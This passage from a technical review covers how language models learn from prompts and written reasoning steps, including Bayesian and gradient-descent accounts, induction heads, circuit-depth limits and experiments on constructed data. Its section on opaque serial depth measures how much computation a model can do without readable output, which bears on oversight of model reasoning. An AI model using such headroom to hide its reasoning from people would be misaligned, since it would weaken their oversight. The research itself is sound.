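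The shape of the curve is weak evidence that models work this way, because other formulas fit about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the typical error was 16.3% of the average probability for the Bayesian curve, 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. The Bayesian curve extrapolated better in small networks trained on artificial text. When the researchers fitted each formula to only the first 5% of the examples, the Bayesian curve's error on the rest was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law. They do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

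Few-shot prompts do not look like ordinary text, a complication that the 1% example leaves out and that Xie and colleagues had to address. A biography moves on from nationality to occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to a new name. They assumed that a separate random process generates the text for each task, that the model has learned the mixture of these processes perfectly, and that the prompted task is one of them. They then proved that the model's predictions become the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries more evidence about the task than the unnatural joins between examples take away. Longer examples carry more evidence, and some of that evidence comes from the inputs alone. This fits the finding that random labels do little harm, since a list of film reviews suggests a sentiment task whatever labels follow them.

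The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the task was already in the training text. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on text from five such processes, the networks could not learn from examples of a sixth. The theorem also cannot explain why larger models do better, because it assumes a perfect fit to the training text. In one comparison, a 16-layer network scored 85% and a 12-layer network scored 81%, although both had the same loss. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that size helps in some way besides lowering the loss. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and both networks scored 98% in a version with a larger vocabulary.

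### Examples as training data

Another theory is that the network runs a learning algorithm within a forward pass, with the examples as its training data. Researchers usually study this with linear regression. Each prompt lists pairs $(x, y)$ that follow $y = wx$ for a new, hidden value of $w$, and the model must predict $y$ for another $x$.

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, would start with a guess for $w$ and repeatedly adjust it to reduce the squared error. Suppose $w$ is 3 and the prompt contains the pair $x = 2$, $y = 6$. Starting from a guess of 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives 2.4 and the second gives 2.88. For a new input of 3, the prediction rises from 0 to 7.2 and then to 8.64, close to the right answer of 9. The guess for $w$ exists only in the network's internal state while it processes the prompt.

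Attention is well suited to this calculation. With several examples and a starting guess of zero, one step of gradient descent predicts

$$\hat{y} = 2\alpha \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The prediction is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one, and an attention layer computes sums of this kind. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, constructed attention layers that perform gradient descent, and reported strong evidence that attention-only networks arrive at the same construction when trained on simple regression problems.

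Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can perform one step of gradient descent with a fixed number of layers. More steps need proportionally more layers. They then trained transformers on prompts of 40 examples with eight input numbers each, and compared the predictions with those of textbook methods. One-layer networks' predictions were closest to those of a single step of gradient descent, but the match was loose. Networks with two to four layers behaved like ridge regression, which keeps the estimated weights small, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares.

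Extra layers therefore allowed a better learning method, which is one possible reason larger models learn more from a prompt. But these networks were trained only on regression, and a language model has to use its layers for many other tasks as well.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

The Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts overlap, because Bayes' rule specifies the best prediction and a learning algorithm is a way of computing one. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers in the prompt, their large networks behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule prescribes, which fits both accounts.

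Tasks outside the training data would better distinguish a network that has learned a general algorithm from one that can only choose among tasks from training, because only the first should find the pattern in a new task. Experiments on constructed data can test this directly.

The speed of learning also gives a clue about which algorithm a network uses. Gradient descent converges slowly when some inputs vary much more than others. Second-order methods avoid this slowdown by also using the curvature of the error. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers implement a second-order method, contrary to von Oswald and colleagues.

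A Bayesian learner must also satisfy the martingale property, which means it can never expect its prediction to move in a particular direction. For example, a Bayesian who starts with no idea how biased a coin is and sees five heads and three tails would predict a 60% chance of heads on the next flip. Another head would raise that to 64% and a tail would lower it to 55%, but weighted by their chances, these two predictions average 60%. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That result counts against exact Bayesian inference, but models may still approximate it, which is how Arora and colleagues interpret the success of their curve.

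### Why a fixed number of layers limits serial computation

For written steps, the central theoretical question is how many operations a network can do in sequence. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and there is a long list of instructions for rearranging them. One person following the list needs one step per instruction. A team can be faster by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

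A transformer asked to track the order of some cups through a list of rearrangements reads the whole list in parallel. But it has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute one after another in a single forward pass, and a long enough list should exceed that limit. If it instead writes down the order of the cups after every instruction, each forward pass only has to make one rearrangement.

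Proofs of such limits treat the network as a circuit of simple logical operations, whose depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. The limit for the cups assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the benefit of written steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input. They assumed that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of that length. If the number of steps also grows only logarithmically, the steps add little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, transformers can solve every problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve, including the cups. With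 a polynomial number of steps, they can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results also require a slight change to how the network normalises its internal values.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They assumed similar numerical precision and a conjecture of the same kind, and showed that a network of fixed depth cannot directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A network of constant size can do both if it writes out the derivation.

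Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers whose numerical precision stays constant as the input grows. Without written steps, such a transformer cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, and the proof of this limit does not rely on a conjecture. With $T$ written steps, it can reproduce any circuit of $T$ operations, as long as the width of its layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

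All of these results concern inputs of unlimited length. They show that a fixed network must fail eventually, but not at what length. If each layer could complete one round of merging, 20 layers would be enough for a million cup instructions, and large models have more layers than that.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure that can be calculated for real models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding up $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ levels. A neuron with four inputs has a depth of 4, because it takes one level to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products, and one to apply the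 neuron's output function. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Designs that use only some of their parameters for each token can be even shallower. An automatic version of the calculation gave a depth of 4,096 for one such model with 91 billion parameters, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

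These figures are upper limits on how much a model could do without writing, and it may do far less. A cleverer circuit might also compute the same function in fewer levels. The figures still show how much a model's design matters. If a model fed its internal state back into itself for 1,000 steps without writing readable text, its opaque depth would be about 1,000 times greater.

At the research organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, gave a more specific rule for which outputs count as readable. Roughly, these must be tokens that got their meaning in pretraining, and developers must not have repurposed them to carry another kind of data. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, internal vectors of length $d$ and an input of $S$ tokens, the depth is about

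$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

A model with 100 layers, vectors of length 16,384 and an input of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 9,000. Doubling the length of the vectors raises this to 9,400, while doubling the layers raises it to 18,000. (Sheffield and colleagues allow different basic operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

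Sheffield and colleagues found that no open model with written reasoning scored above 17,000 on their measure, and that scores have grown little in recent years. Developers have mostly increased serial computation by having models write more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times deeper than the models just before it. Their measure deliberately counts tokens as readable even if reinforcement learning has made the text incomprehensible in practice.

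### What a network can compute and what training finds

Proofs that transformers can run gradient descent, or can solve a problem in written steps, establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make this point about learning algorithms in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, noting that such algorithms require very specific weights, which training may not reach. The small Qwen models described earlier had the capacity to use hundreds of examples or to reason well in writing, but did so only after special training.

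Training can also find a different solution from the one in the proof. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks that came close to ridge regression with narrower layers than the proof's construction needed. A second network, trained to read the internal states, recovered two quantities that the textbook methods use, one at around layer 7 and the other at around layer 12. This suggests that the original networks had learned something like those methods, although they stored the quantities in a more complicated form than the construction did.

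Impossibility results apply to every set of weights. If their assumptions hold, no amount of training will let a fixed-depth network track the five cups through arbitrarily long lists without generating intermediate steps.

### Learning single steps and combining them

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) worked out conditions under which a model trained only on individual steps can combine them into a longer solution it has never seen. In one of their illustrations, a model learns to translate English into French and French into German, then translates English into German by way of French.

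Suppose a problem takes $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each, and $R_i$ is the model's average loss per token on step $i$ when all earlier steps are right. Liang and colleagues proved that

$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is the expected loss on the final answer and $B$ is a cap on the loss for any one token.

The proof uses the fact that a wrong final answer must have a first wrong step, with only correct steps before it. It is therefore enough to know how often the model errs when all the earlier work is correct. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the right token had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. This adds at least $0.69/k$ to the average loss over a step of $k$ tokens, so a model with a low loss can make only a few mistakes. With five steps of ten tokens each and an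 average loss of 0.001 nats per token, at most 7.2% of final answers can be wrong.

The multiplier in front of the sum does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum usually grows with each added step. In the worst case, every mistake carries through to the answer and the error grows in proportion to $T$.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the error that comes from having only $n$ training examples of each step. This part of the error grows with $\sqrt{T/n}$, more slowly than the number of steps $T$, because the same network learns from the examples of all the steps together. To keep it constant, a problem with four times as many steps needs four times as many examples of each step.

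The result assumes that the text at each point contains everything the model needs for the next step, and that the training steps resemble those in the full problem. If the steps differ, the bound gains an extra term for the mismatch. The theory also assumes direct training on correct steps, so it does not cover reinforcement learning or searches through many attempts.

The researchers tested these ideas by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to apply operations such as reversing or rotating to short strings of symbols. Each training set in the table contained about 5,000 steps. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

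| Training | 3 operations | 5 operations | 7 operations | 9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations, written steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Chains of three, written steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Single operations, direct answer | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Chains of three, direct answer | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Written steps helped greatly, but training on single operations did not transfer well to long chains. If each step in a chain of nine had succeeded as often as in a chain of three, the first model would have scored about 77% instead of 22%. The likely reason is that the model writes out the remaining operations at every step, but its training examples never contained a list of nine. According to the theory, this kind of mismatch can cause failures.

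Longer training chains largely solved this problem, even for new combinations. In another test, the researchers left one operation out of all the longer training chains, so the model practised it only on its own. Accuracy on chains of nine was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. When the model no longer wrote down the current string and the remaining operations at each step, average accuracy on chains of seven fell from 85% to 68%.

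Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included operations such as reversing a list. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recombine steps, but it does not show how much training it takes to learn them.

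## Experiments on models trained on constructed data

Researchers can rarely tell whether a task appeared in a language model's training text, because the text is often secret and too large to search thoroughly. Some therefore train models on data they construct themselves, using random numbers, strings of letters or facts about invented people. Because they know everything in the training data, they can tell whether a model is recalling an answer, recombining familiar parts or learning from the prompt. They can also change one property of the data, train again and see what difference it makes.

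### Induction heads

The simplest way to learn from a prompt is to notice that something has come up before. Suppose a text about invented people begins "Mira Voss called. Then Mira". A reader would guess that "Voss" comes next without knowing anything about her. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two attention heads in different layers can make the same guess. If each word is one token, it works like this:

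1. In an earlier layer, the first head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Voss" now records that the token before it was "Mira".
2. In a later layer, the second head works at the second "Mira". It searches for a position that records "Mira" as the token before it, and finds "Voss".
3. The second head copies "Voss" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

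The second head is the induction head. Its rule works for any pair of tokens, so the researchers could identify such heads by giving a network the same sequence of random tokens twice, where nothing it had memorised would help. (The networks themselves had trained on ordinary text.)

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token about one and a half times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer networks showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads, as expected if the ability depends on two heads working in sequence.

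Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers also changed the design to let a head use information about the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. One-layer networks then learned from context, and deeper ones learned to do so earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

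They did not run the removal test on their largest models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each from training. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is therefore mainly correlational. A network might also be learning to combine its layers in other useful ways at the same point in training.

The gain of 0.4 nats was about the same in models of many sizes, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models benefit more from examples. However, this measure averages over ordinary text, where much of the gain comes from repeated names and phrases. Larger models also already predict the 50th token better, so the same gain may be harder to achieve. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads can also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In a prompt of labelled film reviews, such a head could find earlier reviews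 that resemble the new one and copy their labels.

Copying can also cause mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once a network had formed induction heads, it became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

### Which training data produce in-context learning

Next-token prediction does not explicitly train a network to learn from prompts. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of the training data that produce this ability. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight labelled characters and then a ninth for the network to label. In the basic version, every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise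 the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence.

Two tests separated these strategies. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model could learn the labels only from the examples in the sequence. The other used characters from training that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to recall their labels from memory.

In-context learning emerged only when the character to be labelled recurred within many of the training sequences and the data contained many different characters, each of them rare. Natural text has both properties. An unusual name, for example, may be absent from most documents but appear ten times in one. In-context learning improved when Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and again when they rotated and mirrored the characters to make 12,800. It also improved when a character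 had several possible labels but kept the same one throughout a sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a conversation.

These changes made memorising less useful or harder, and the networks generally memorised less as they learned more from context. Some networks also lost part of their in-context learning later in training as memorisation took over. Large language models clearly both memorise and learn from context, and the distribution of their training data may explain why. When a few characters were very common and most were rare, a single network could memorise the common ones and still learn new ones from context. The best balance came when the tenth most common character appeared about a tenth as often as the most common. Words in many natural languages have roughly this distribution.

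The design of the network also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, failed to learn from context on the same data, even with the same number of parameters.

### How many tasks a network needs

Recognising a new character from examples is easier than learning a new rule. If the Bayesian account of in-context learning described earlier is right, a network uses the prompt to choose among its training tasks, so it should fail when none of them fits. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

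Suppose the hidden number $w$ in $y = wx$ is always either 1 or 4 in training. A new prompt contains the pairs $x = 2$, $y = 6$ and $x = 1$, $y = 3$. A network that can only use the two training values will use 4, which fits these pairs better than 1, and predict 12 for $x = 3$. A network that has learned ridge regression will predict about 8.6 (with the noise level used in the experiment), close to the correct 9.

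Raventós and colleagues used tasks with eight hidden numbers and prompts with up to 16 noisy examples. They varied the number of different training tasks but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 tasks, the network made predictions as if it were choosing among the tasks it had been trained on. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, the best method across all tasks of this kind.

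The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Below it, further training on the same tasks made the network better at choosing among them, whereas above it, further training brought the network closer to ridge regression. The network then did slightly worse on its training tasks than if it had chosen among them, but much better on new ones. A network can therefore learn a method that goes beyond its training tasks, which an exact Bayesian with those tasks as its prior would not do. The networks that Xie and colleagues trained on five text-generating processes may have failed on a sixth because five were too few.

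Larger networks needed more tasks before they learned a general method. A network with half as many layers and half the width had a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks, and adding layers or width raised the threshold. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. A likely explanation is that larger networks can memorise more tasks before a general method becomes the easier solution.

The new tasks were still linear regression with eight inputs, so only the hidden numbers were new. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a network can learn an unfamiliar kind of rule.

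### Local training data and written steps

*Why think step by step?* (2023) reports that written reasoning steps help when the training data cover overlapping neighbourhoods, meaning small groups of closely related things that share members with other groups.

For example, suppose some documents report the rain and the river level, others report the river level and whether the ferry ran, and none mention both the rain and the ferry. After rain the river is high 90% of the time, and on dry days 10% of the time. The ferry is cancelled on 80% of days with a high river and 10% of the others. The chance of a cancellation after rain is then

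$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73,$$

compared with 0.17 on a dry day. If it rains on half of all days, the overall rate is 0.45.

A model asked directly about the ferry after rain has never seen the two together and might guess about 45%. If it first writes down a likely river level, it can predict the river from the rain and the ferry from the river, both of which are familiar, and its answers will be right on average. The benefit depends on strong links. If the river were high on 60% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones, the true rates would be 52% and 38%, so ignoring the rain would cause a much smaller error. The model also wouldn't need the intermediate step if many documents mentioned the rain and the ferry together.

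This explanation of why written steps help does not depend on the number of layers. Even if a network has enough layers to combine the two links internally, its training may never have given it the opportunity to learn how.

### The "mirage" study of chain of thought

If written steps work by joining familiar pieces, a network should be able to join them in new ways. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that this ability is very limited. They trained networks from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. In a typical problem, the network must apply F1 and then F2. Given APPL, it writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

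They then tested the networks on problems that differed from the training data. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, on the same kind of data. The table gives the percentage of problems for which both the steps and the answer were right.

| Test | Example of training → test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations | F1 F1 → F1 F1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
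| New combination | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 → F2 F2 | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One operation new | F1 F1 → F1 F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both operations new | F1 F1 → F2 F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are weak evidence about reasoning, because neither a network nor a person could interpret the symbol F2 without having seen it before. The second row is more informative because the network had used both operations many times. It wrote the right intermediate string every time but almost always got the final answer wrong.

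An example from a network trained only on F1 followed by F2 suggests what went wrong. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then wrote F2 instead of F1 and moved the first letter to the end. It followed the order from training instead of the one requested. The training data for the new-combination test allow the same mistake. They contain three of the four possible pairs, and whenever F2 comes first, F1 comes second, so a network that learns "after F2, apply F1" makes no errors in training. The failure therefore shows that the network learned a different rule from the one the researchers intended, but the training data did not distinguish between the two.

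Networks could also reach right answers through wrong steps. Shifting the letters along the alphabet and then rotating the string gives the same result as rotating first. Networks trained on one order and tested on the other got every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. When Zhao, Tan and colleagues used rotation and reversal, where order matters, accuracy on the answers also fell to zero.

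Changing the length was just as damaging. Networks trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. Both fine-tuned models solved every problem with two operations, the number they had trained on, but almost none with one or three.

Performance fell more gradually when the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. With 5% noise, Llama 3 8B solved 32% of the problems and Qwen3 14B solved 10%. With 30% noise, they solved about 1% and 0.2%. Some of these changes alter the problem. For instance, deleting one of two operations turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, so this test partly repeats the test of length.

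A little more training fixed many of the failures. Networks quickly learned an unfamiliar combination when it made up only 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. That would be about 69 examples in a training set that used each of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings once. Zhao, Tan and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But so few examples cannot teach the answers to hundreds of thousands of other strings. The network must have applied a rule to strings it had not practised with that combination, which fits badly with the idea that it only reproduces memorised patterns. For unfamiliar arrangements of letters, the extra training helped only if the new examples were close to the test strings.

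### How far the mirage result extends

These results may not apply to large language models, because the networks were tiny and trained only on letter puzzles. The smallest had 62,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has nearly three million times as many. Zhao, Tan and colleagues repeated the tests with networks of up to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern. Larger networks scored higher on problems close to the training data and needed fewer new examples to correct a failure, but they also failed on problems further away.

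Those runs answer the objection about size but not the one about narrow training, since even the 3-billion-parameter networks were trained only on letter puzzles. The two pretrained models had been trained on a wide range of text, but were then fine-tuned for 24,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about three million examples in a single rigid format. A model can learn from such training that every problem has exactly two operations. If so, its failure on three reflects the fine-tuning and doesn't necessarily show what it could have done with a clear explanation in ordinary language.

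The results described earlier from Liang and colleagues support this interpretation. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on single string operations, and it solved 92% of three-operation problems when it wrote out its steps. Qwen3 14B was trained on two-step problems and solved 0.3% of three-step ones. The studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Liang and colleagues taught each step as a separate problem, so the model did not learn a fixed sequence.

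Zhao, Tan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that performance depends on the difference between training and test data. They prove that, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\delta$ the small chance that the bound fails. $\Delta$ measures how different the two sets of problems are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. When every test problem uses a new combination, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss that can occur. It is then true of any network, including one that generalises perfectly, so it cannot explain the failures.

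### Joining invented facts without written steps

In the letter puzzles, the networks could write their intermediate results. Without written steps, models answered very few two-hop questions about real facts when the bridge, the answer linking the two hops, was a year, but it was hard to rule out every shortcut in those tests. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided such shortcuts by inventing the facts.

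The researchers made up 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on them. The two facts in a chain always appeared in separate documents, in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then tested the models on the other 243 chains.

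All four models learned the single facts and mostly answered the new two-hop questions correctly if they could write down the spouse's name. Without that step, they did no better than chance. The two open models also gave the right city no higher probability than a city from another question picked at random.

One earlier explanation for such failures was that the model may store the second fact in layers too early to use the result of the first. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. They point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would already be in the right order, so this problem alone could not reduce accuracy to chance. Training the model to represent the spouse's name internally did not help either, because it learned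 to do this only for the chains it was trained on.

Under other conditions, Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts without written steps. It did so when the facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt along with ten unrelated chains of facts. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers trained it on the statement that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so it was right on about 30% of the questions for which it had both facts.

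This success shows that some language models can join separately learned facts internally, because no training document could have linked the invented Nadia with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. But Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made such a difference.

### Exposure during pretraining

One possible explanation is that pretraining has to show a network how particular people or things take part in combinations. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. To control all of pretraining, they invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, birthplace, university, friend and enemy, and trained small networks from scratch on their biographies.

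For half of the people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half had only ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies were all in that half too. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the first half. The table shows accuracy on new questions about the remaining quarter and the second half.

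| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Remaining quarter of first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Friend named: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
| Friend not named: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 76% | 1% |

The networks never learned to answer two-hop questions about the second half, even when they had learned both single facts involved. Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure to combinations in pretraining is necessary. A similar network based on Meta's Llama design gave the same result.

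The networks may have done little combining even in the first half. The sentence about Marcus's unnamed friend contains the answer to the two-hop question, so a network could recall it without combining facts. The version that names Delia Crane may have failed because the network could predict "Ashford" from her name and had no need to connect it with Marcus. Accuracy on three-hop questions, which no training sentence answered, never rose above 2%. The researchers suggest that the networks learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

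The Scala experiment also qualifies their conclusion. Nadia was new to Llama 3 8B, yet the model sometimes combined the fact about her with one it already knew. Unlike the people in the second half, she was linked to something that pretraining had covered widely. Scala appears in many documents and in many relations to other things. Perhaps the bridge needs this exposure but the starting point does not. That would also fit the finding that models did much better on real two-hop questions when the bridge was a country than when it was a year, though none of these studies tested the idea directly.

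### What carries over to large models

Successes in these experiments can be generalised to large language models more safely than failures can. If a small transformer can learn regression tasks that were absent from its training data, then the transformer design does not limit models to choosing among familiar tasks. A failure may only reflect what the researchers left out of the data. Llama 3 8B appears unable to combine facts in one experiment by Balesni and colleagues but able to in another, and they warn that artificial training can hide abilities and shortcuts can exaggerate them.

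Ordinary text also has more of the properties that mattered. It contains many kinds of task, rare words that recur within a document, and long passages that mention related facts together. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such passages could substitute for explicit two-hop statements. There is also no obvious way to count the tasks in a large collection of web text, so the threshold for regression cannot be used to predict which new tasks a given language model should be able to learn.

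More parameters did not make up for narrow training data in any of these experiments. When Karmim and colleagues trained networks without two-hop statements, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% from 124 million to 774 million parameters. Larger regression networks needed more tasks before they learned the general method. By contrast, the GPT-3 models were trained on varied text, and the larger ones gained more from examples. The benefit of size probably depends on training data being varied enough to make general methods more useful than memorised answers.

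## Training on some tasks and testing on others

Researchers can't fully control what is in a full-size language model's pretraining data, but they can control which tasks it is trained on afterwards. If they leave out some kinds of task and the model's scores on those kinds still rise, training on the other tasks must have caused the improvement. This is stronger evidence of generalisation when the held-out tasks differ more from the training tasks, because two datasets with different names can test almost the same thing.

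### Instruction tuning in small and large models

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues collected the instructions that other researchers had written for the online workers who built nine language datasets. They divided these into 61 small tasks in six categories, such as writing questions, answering them and classifying text. They then fine-tuned BART, a model with 140 million parameters, on some of the tasks and compared it with GPT-3, which received the same instructions but no fine-tuning. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched a reference answer.

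| Held-out tasks | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from each category | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| Every task that involves writing questions | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Every task from one dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| A single task | 20 | 56 | 33 |

BART outperformed GPT-3, a model more than 1,000 times its size, after training on similar tasks, but did worse than GPT-3 when its training excluded the whole category being tested. Some of BART's wins also depended on the prompt format, because the instructions included examples of wrong answers. Removing these examples raised GPT-3's score in the first row from 24 to 44, and BART's from 32 to 35.

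Varying the number of training tasks is a better way to measure the benefit of training on other tasks than comparing BART's two columns, because a model without instructions cannot determine what a new task requires. Training on more tasks improved BART's performance on unseen tasks when it had instructions, but not otherwise.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tried the same idea on the 137-billion-parameter base version of LaMDA. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups and wrote about ten instructions for each dataset. For each group they tested, they trained a separate model without that group's datasets. They also left out groups that were too similar, so a model tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another was not trained to recognise paraphrases. The resulting models, called FLAN, beat the 175-billion-parameter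 GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt, although that count uses whichever instruction worked best on development data.

Scores on held-out groups generally rose as the researchers added training groups, and had not levelled off at seven groups. Models trained on the same tasks without instructions did substantially worse, so practice alone was not enough. FLAN gained little on tasks where an instruction adds nothing, beating the base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly consist of finishing a sentence or paragraph.

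Wei and colleagues then repeated the training on models of five sizes. The training substantially improved scores on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning the 40 or so training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

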